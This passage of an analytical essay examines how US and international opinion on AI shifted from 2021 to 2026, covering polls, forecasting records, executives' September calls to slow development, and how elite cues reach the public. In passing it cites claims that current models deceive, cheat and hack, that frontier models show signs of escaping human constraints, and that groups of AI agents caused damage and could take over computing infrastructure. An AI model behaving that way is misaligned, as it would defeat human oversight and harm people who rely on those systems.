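Public opinion about AI has already changed abruptly once, in 2023. The clearest record comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation that has asked almost the same question six times since 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By early August 2023 it had risen to 52%, and every reading since has been between 50% and 52%. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, put it at 52%, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

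The 2021 version also described AI as programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech, but this probably made little difference, because the first two readings are so close. Concern rose 14 points in under eight months and then barely changed for three years, while AI improved greatly.

Americans' familiarity with AI grew gradually, while their concern about it jumped. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of US adults had heard or read a lot about AI in 2022, 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026.

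Perhaps most people decided how they felt about AI soon after chatbots appeared, and later news didn't change their minds. But Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was uneasy in 2023 and frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. There is some evidence that feelings have become stronger. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

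### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Something similar happened in Switzerland. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people there in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023, weighting both samples to match the adult population. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, picking a job applicant to interview, ending a patient's therapy, and releasing a prisoner.

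Averaged over the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted humans to decide with no AI involved rose from 18% to 26%. Most people still preferred some combination of human and AI, but that share fell from 72% to 67%.

Baumann and colleagues questioned different people each time, so their data can't show which individuals changed their minds. They also had no country without ChatGPT for comparison, so other events in those 17 months may have contributed to the change. ChatGPT is still a plausible cause, since 96% of respondents had heard of it by the second survey and 45% had tried it.

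If ChatGPT was the cause, it affected opinion even about uses that hardly anyone had tried it for, such as deciding whether to release a prisoner. People may have formed a general impression of AI and applied it to uses they knew little about. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios, but men's fell significantly only for loans.

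### Young and old have moved in opposite directions

Pew's national average has stayed flat since 2023 because two large changes roughly cancel out. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
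| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Every age group became more worried in 2023. Since then, concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The margins of error are wider for single age groups, but the older group's figure has fallen every year, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

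The expectation of job losses may partly explain young people's worry. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But it can't explain why people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned, since 72% of them also expect job losses, slightly more than in 2024.

Answers to another repeated question have moved less steadily. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among people under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Gallup and Pew agree about the young, but disagree about whether the country as a whole became less negative about AI between 2023 and 2025. However, they asked different questions, and a person can think that AI has done little harm so far and still worry about its increased use.

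### Did the shocks of 2026 change public opinion?

Americans were becoming more negative about AI before the two most alarming AI events of 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face hack. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The poll came out on 30 March, a week or more before the announcement and over three months before the hack.

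People did not feel more affected by AI over this period. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21% thought AI had a lot of impact on their day-to-day life, the same as in April 2025, while the share who saw no impact rose from 14% to 17%. Their pessimism probably came more from what they heard or expected than from their own experience.

The best evidence on how Mythos affected public opinion comes from a survey of the same people before and after its announcement. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,241 adults answered in February to March and again in June to July. The share of the full sample who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are within the margin of error. During the same months, the treasury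 secretary called an urgent meeting of financial executives and the president signed an order.

Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area did change a lot, rising from 49% to 61%, and it rose by about as much among people who answered both times. Public opinion about AI can evidently change quickly when the issue is local construction. This counts somewhat against Amodei's theory that anger at data centres is largely an outlet for broader anxiety about AI, because expectations about AI's overall impact did not get worse. He could still be right if people were already anxious and had only just begun to direct that anxiety at data centres.

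The Hugging Face hack's effect on public opinion is harder to assess because none of the three pollsters, Annenberg, Pew and Rutgers, asked the same question shortly before and shortly after it. Annenberg's interviews ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach and two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Pew's latest survey is from June. Rutgers surveyed people in August, but it compares their answers with results from 2024.

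Different pollsters' questions about the speed of AI can be compared, with some care. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults in February whether AI was advancing too quickly. 63% said yes, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it too slow, and 16% weren't sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too quickly in an AP-NORC poll on 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

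The polls don't suggest that the hack greatly increased the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. That share was about the same in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll if we count Pew's unsure respondents. However, AP-NORC's published answers have no "not sure" group. If we leave out Pew's unsure respondents, 75% of the rest said "too quickly", so the share could have fallen by about ten points.

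Poll wording and method affect the results about as much as any event of 2026. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% said AI was moving too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 60% of registered voters in a Fox News poll said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. This 11-point difference is as large as Quinnipiac's change over a year. A newspaper comparing the two polls could report a sharp rise or fall in concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

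### Slow, pause or stop

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but it's less clear by how much. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

A year earlier, just under two thirds of adults had supported an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven", according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The two results are compatible, because people may accept a pause that ends once AI is safe but reject a permanent one. Still, a campaigner could use the earlier poll to claim a mandate for a halt, and an AI company could use the later one to claim that the public opposes a halt. A government could not rely on either poll to decide what to do if nobody could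 prove that AI was safe.

Most voters also dislike the idea of superintelligence once someone has described it to them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette, the public affairs and strategic communications firm behind the poll, defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The definition helps people who have never heard the term, but mentioning persuasion may make the idea sound more sinister than mentioning medicine would. A single poll cannot show whether opposition is rising.

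In 2022 and 2023, the Swiss researchers told their respondents to ignore "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films. By 2026, a communications firm was asking voters about such systems before an election.

### Opinion in other countries

Americans seem more worried about AI than most. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Lower concern doesn't mean that people in those countries want AI to go unregulated.

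Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries. In a conjoint experiment, respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally. Respondents therefore had to choose between things they might otherwise say they want, such as safety and innovation.

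People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preference was clear but far from the near-unanimity that questions without a trade-off can produce. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China people also leaned towards safety, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preferences for government and for international rules were about a quarter as large.

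The results are discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty between the United States and China, because their publics were the least enthusiastic about international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Americans and Chinese might still accept a particular treaty, since even the less popular kinds of proposal got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

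Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs. The privileged group cared less about putting safety first but more about having governments rather than firms in charge. Few of these people have any say over AI policy, so this is only weak evidence about the views of officials or company leaders. But it gives some reason to doubt that wealthier, better-educated people simply hold a more cautious version of everyone else's opinion.

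### How informed are the answers?

Pollsters usually ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI and rarely test it. Gallup found that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, though some of them would presumably do badly on a test.

Most people at least seem to have something real in mind when they think of AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what technology came to mind first, about three in ten people named chatbots, while only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. About half of adults now use chatbots. In 2021 people were probably thinking of voice assistants or film robots, and now many are thinking of ChatGPT, so the question Pew has asked since 2021 has probably changed in meaning more than its small change in wording suggests. This shift may explain some of the jump in 2023.

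Gallup came closest to asking about capability. In 2023 and 2026, it asked whether AI performs various tasks better than people, worse, or about the same. The share answering "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, but hardly changed for making hiring recommendations. Overall, Americans still thought AI was worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both years. They may be right about some of these tasks, and respondents could have taken "AI" to mean a free chatbot or the best model in the world. Still, the changes are small given how much AI improved over those three years, which fits the idea that beliefs about AI's capability lag behind its actual capability.

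People are more willing to admit ignorance about some questions than others. In Annenberg's survey in February and March, only 9% were unsure whether AI's effect on the country would be good or bad, but 26% were unsure about its effect on household utility costs and 30% about its effect on competition with China, both of which politicians constantly bring up. Only 1% had no answer when asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but 33% couldn't say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Some of these differences may come from how prominently the questionnaire offered "not sure" as an answer. But the Swiss survey offered it explicitly, and less than 1% of answers in 2023 used it. Those questions were about what people found acceptable, which they can answer without knowing how anything works.

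General unease about AI is therefore a poor guide to what people would decide. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports another Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, but voters agreed little about who should regulate AI.

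Many people also lack confidence in the institutions most likely to manage AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, more than trusted either one. People can consistently want more regulation from a government they expect to do it badly, but a legislator would struggle to tell whether such voters want a new agency, stricter courts or different politicians.

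People also judge unfamiliar uses of AI by their general view of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Few people know much about military technology, so Jungherr and colleagues expected them to rely on mental shortcuts. The best predictor of support was whether a person thought AI was beneficial in general. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more willing to support military uses, perhaps because they thought their country needed AI weapons to protect itself. If so, pollsters can't assume that people who worry about AI want restrictions on it.

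### What people can judge without technical knowledge

Many of the most important questions about AI aren't technical, so dismissing these answers would be a mistake. People who say AI is moving "too fast" usually mean too fast for something, such as schools, courts or their own careers, and they often know more about those things than AI researchers do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told reporters for the AP story in Fortune that his main worry was losing his job. "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7," he said. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but he doesn't need to understand neural networks to know what driverless trucks would do to his income. On trust, too, people can judge whether a company has kept its promises without being able to build its product.

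Some evidence suggests that people's answers express real opinions. People who expected AI to harm the country in Annenberg's first survey tended to expect the same four months later. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64, whereas random answers would give roughly zero. In all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues studied, the least popular military use was letting AI apply lethal force with no human control, so people make at least one distinction that experts consider important. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who know more about AI support regulating it more, which makes it less likely that the demand for regulation comes mostly from ignorance.

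People can judge the pace of AI less reliably when companies keep their best models to themselves. They may think AI is developing too fast and still underestimate its speed. In March, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Americans also expect much less from AI by 2030 than Anthropic's staff do. If the staff are right, many people who now think the pace is acceptable might change their minds, but some decisions would be irreversible by then.

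In May 2026 the White House was deciding whether to require companies to submit their models for testing, and whether the government should get 90 days with each model or 30. Polls already showed that most voters wanted more regulation. Data that Lundgren and Tallberg had collected the previous December suggest that Americans would rather have the government in charge than the companies, which is an argument for mandatory testing. But the polls were no help in choosing between 90 days and 30. If asked, respondents would probably have done little more than guess, unless they had first spent time learning about the issue, as they do in a deliberative poll.

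## How quickly have experts, company leaders and politicians changed their minds?

Officials, advisers and executives chose between 90 days and 30, and whether they chose well depends partly on how fast AI improves. Many experts and company leaders have made public predictions about this, often with dates and numbers, so anyone can check how wrong they were and how quickly they changed their minds.

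### Who underestimated AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, a good rule was to expect it in six to 18 months.

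| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
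| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, and still far too low.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and the AI sceptic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

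Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

The timing of Todd's review makes forecasters look somewhat more pessimistic than they were. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and Todd scored them in October. By then, results could already have passed a forecast that was too low, but a forecast that was too high couldn't be proved wrong until the end of the year. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the frontier companies by the end of the year may turn out to be too high. The timing can't explain the enormous errors in the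 mathematics forecasts, though. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Company leaders did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small online tally of prominent predictions. By early September, it had judged five predictions, and four had failed. The failures included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, the tally counts a prediction as failed even if it comes true soon after its deadline, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. For someone planning a law, expecting a capability a year too early is usually a smaller mistake than expecting it 28 years too late.

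Prominent sceptics can also be badly wrong. Luu checked the predictions of Ed Zitron, the most widely cited sceptic Luu had come across, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Because this prediction was about business rather than what AI can do, it is weak evidence of sceptics' technical judgment.

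### How far forecasters have moved

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, provides the most direct measurement of changing minds. The institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Panelists used a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

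| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' forecasts moved almost three times as far as the public's, and the superforecasters' moved more than five times as far. The superforecasters had started well below the experts, so they had further to rise. Forecasts rose by more than a point for 15% of participants and fell by more than a point for 11%.

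The panel's expected dates for AGI still look distant. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

These dates depend heavily on the definition. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as employing a person. A company could have AI that does nearly all of its research long before then, and the panel wouldn't count that system if the company didn't sell it.

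Panelists were also forecasting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, so they were partly predicting expert opinion. If Yudkowsky is right that the signs will always be arguable, that agreement could come well after AGI does. Questions about what other panelists will think are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers objected to how it had presented one such question, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

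AI had almost reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, METR reported that Mythos could already manage 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has changed its mind more often. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which takeoff happens during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace had continued, takeoff would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

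In April the group moved its dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that over three months Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had barely changed.

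METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

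Five days is very fast, but all six forecasters were responding to the same uncertain estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be. They also warned that they had published quickly and that their modelling might contain errors.

In late 2026, a legislator who asked experts for a date could have heard 2027 from this group and 2050 from the institute's panel. Some of the gap comes from the different definitions, and the panel answered six months before METR's estimate came out. But a legislator who doesn't know this may reasonably conclude that the experts have no idea.

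### The September shift

Company leaders changed their public position over a few weeks in the late summer of 2026. Their companies had already signed the August letter in favour of pacing. In the second week of September, OpenAI published a long statement supporting mandatory national safety rules. It also said it would back international ways of deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that Altman called that week for a compact between Washington and Beijing.

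On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman agreed within hours, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Musk, who founded xAI, shared the essay and wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk and Hassabis had both responded by 16 September, when Huamani summarised the industry's positions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026).

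Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

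METR's estimate later supported the first reason, although METR dated the acceleration from October 2025 rather than the summer. METR published its assessment eight weeks after the essay, so outsiders initially had to largely trust Amodei on this. The second reason contains a forecast that people will be able to assess by September 2027, at least if nobody makes the agents safer before then.

Amodei still thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 made little sense then, and asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, cheat or hack. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would, he says, have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks even an extra year or two could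 greatly reduce the danger.

This is a good argument about laboratory research but a less convincing one about politics. Officials could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws, train inspectors and start talks with China, and none of that required a model that could hack. Amodei writes that slowing down now would give society more time for "the necessary public deliberations". Those deliberations could have started earlier, although people would have been harder to interest in dangers that no existing system posed.

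The shift was probably less sudden than it looks. Musk had warned about AI for years, Amodei had written at length about its risks, and Altman had set out much of his position days before the essay. In September, the head of a leading company publicly asked for slower progress and explained how it might work. That was new, and it let others agree without being the first to suggest that their own industry slow down. This resembles Kuran's account of hidden preferences, though there is no record of what each man privately believed in the spring.

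Commercial interests may also have played a part. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was the largest AI company by revenue in September, at around $65 billion a year, and a slowdown can help whoever is ahead. That advantage doesn't explain why competitors agreed so readily, and Anthropic has also accepted some setbacks. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

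### Who else moved, and who objected

Some influential people outside the companies also changed their minds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews many AI researchers follow, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where the 2024 survey had been so wrong.

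In China, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that month called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong. The essay is a sign to officials that they can discuss the subject openly, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. Such a sign matters because officials may have more to lose than American executives by raising the subject first.

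Other technology leaders opposed a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that every company is already able to train its models safely and has an incentive to do so, partly because it could be liable for the harm they cause. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were sufficient and that "we don't need any new laws". Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, so Huang has an interest in companies continuing to train larger models.

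Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the goal of safety but objected to Anthropic treating its model too much like a person. By early December he was saying there was "no path forward without regulation".

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that only large companies could afford to comply with the rules. Someone could accept this objection, or Zuckerberg's argument, and still think that AI is becoming dangerous very quickly. Much of the public dispute among elites is about who should set the pace and who should pay for it, and more evidence about AI's capabilities would not settle either question.

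President Trump has moved less than the company leaders, judging by what his administration has done. His June order was voluntary, and so was the accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. This is a small change from the hands-off approach of 2025. On 30 November, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis again argued for limits on AI, and Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

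Eleven weeks is a very short time for Congress to pass a law, so this doesn't show that politicians had ignored the companies, but it does show how much faster an executive can act. In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access without waiting for a law or for other companies, but he could not bind his competitors without the help of people who had not yet changed their minds.

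### Agreeing about today but not about 2030

Company staff and the public disagree much more about what AI will do than about what it can do now. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues asked both groups when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make such a discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

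The true share for the public is probably a little lower than 39%. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* excludes adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of the public sample, depending on the question. Counting them would reduce the share to between 31% and 34%. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

On average, employed adults thought that AI could do 28% of their work by 2030, while the staff said 75%. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied US growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. An economy that kept growing at the public's rate would double in about 13 years, compared with about four years and five months at the staff's rate. The staff's figure is close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

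Two groups can agree about what AI can do now but disagree widely about what it will do in a few years, and a poll about today's AI would miss that disagreement. Suppose both groups put AI's capability at the end of 2026 at 1, but one expects it to double every year and the other every six months. They would expect 2 and 4 by the end of 2027, and 16 and 256 by the end of 2030.

If the public and insiders disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, showing people what current models can do won't close the gap, because they already know that and still expect less progress over the next few years than insiders do. Comparing old forecasts with what happened would be more useful. Todd's review gives the public a modest reason to move towards the insiders' view, since company leaders' forecasts have been more accurate than those of superforecasters or ordinary citizens. But 18 months of forecasts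 can't show whether the trend will last until 2030.

Waiting would also close the gap, but a major decision might come first. In the example, anyone could tell by the end of 2027 which group was right. By then, a company might already have let its models run its research, and the people who expected slower progress would have accurate beliefs about AI only after that decision.

Part of the gap is about what AI can do now. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Beliefs about time saved were also the largest contributor to the difference in implied growth. The researchers think the groups have much the same theory of how AI affects jobs but different experiences of what it can do.

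That difference could mislead either group. Many of the staff write software, which AI does unusually well, and they may wrongly expect nurses and builders to see similar gains. The public mostly uses released models, for tasks that may not reveal much of what the models can do. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, described AI as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory", but people who mainly experience the daily use have little reason to be terrified.

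Public expectations can move fairly quickly, at least on a specific question. When the pollster repeated the survey with 7,613 adults on 17 to 24 September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030, up five points from August, which is probably too large a change to be chance. Amodei's essay had come out days before, and AI had apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem that month, but it isn't clear which, if either, contributed to the rise. Implied growth rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. People apparently came to expect more of AI in science without expecting much more from it in the economy.

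### How elite opinion reaches the public

Most people will never read Amodei's essay or METR's assessment, but they may hear that a politician or company leader is worried and treat that as a cue. The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how this works in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People who follow politics closely receive more messages from elites, and they are also more likely to notice when a message conflicts with their loyalties or values. People tend to accept a message unless they notice such a conflict. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever considerations come to mind at that moment.

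The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore the chance that they receive it times the chance that they then accept it. The following invented numbers illustrate this for a message that AI development should slow down, first when all party leaders support it, and then when the leaders of a voter's own party oppose it.

| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it if all leaders agree | Persuaded | Accept it if own party's leaders object | Persuaded |
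|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 72% | 20% | 18% |

Attentive people change their minds the most when elites agree, but they divide along party lines when elites do. If one party's leaders support the slowdown and the other's object, 72% of attentive voters in the supporting party come to support it, compared with 18% in the objecting party. Inattentive voters hardly change in either case, because few of them hear the message. Zaller found this pattern in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders supported the war, attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. By 1970 leaders had divided, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives mostly had not.

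American voters are not yet sharply divided by party on AI. In a late 2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI (Anthropic 2026, as reported in Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*). Zaller's account suggests that this could change quickly if party leaders took opposite sides. If Trump campaigned against slowing AI, Republicans who follow politics closely might come to oppose a slowdown within months. His support for a slowdown could instead persuade many people whom AI companies can't reach.

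The leaders who changed their positions in September were not well placed to persuade the public. In the same survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. Amodei also wrote mainly about losing control of AI, while the public's most common fear, held by 64%, was job loss. Independent experts would be more credible, but they disagree about the dates by decades, so someone who hears one expert say 2027 and another say 2050 can keep the view they already had.

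The cues can't have created the public's opinion on the pace of AI, because most Americans already thought in February, seven months before Amodei's essay, that AI was advancing too quickly. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew described the difference between a wary public and highly optimistic insiders as "night and day". A year later, several of the most prominent insiders wanted AI to advance more slowly, as most of the public had, though they still expected far more from AI than the public did.

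## How much public awareness does a government need before it acts?

By late 2026 most Americans and several of the most powerful AI executives wanted AI to advance more slowly, yet Congress had passed no law to slow it. Political scientists have compared what governments do with what the public wants for decades, and they haven't found a minimum share of the public that must know or care about an issue before a government acts. Governments often disregard what very large majorities want. They also pass laws that few voters have heard of, probably including the main American laws on frontier AI.

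### How often policy follows opinion

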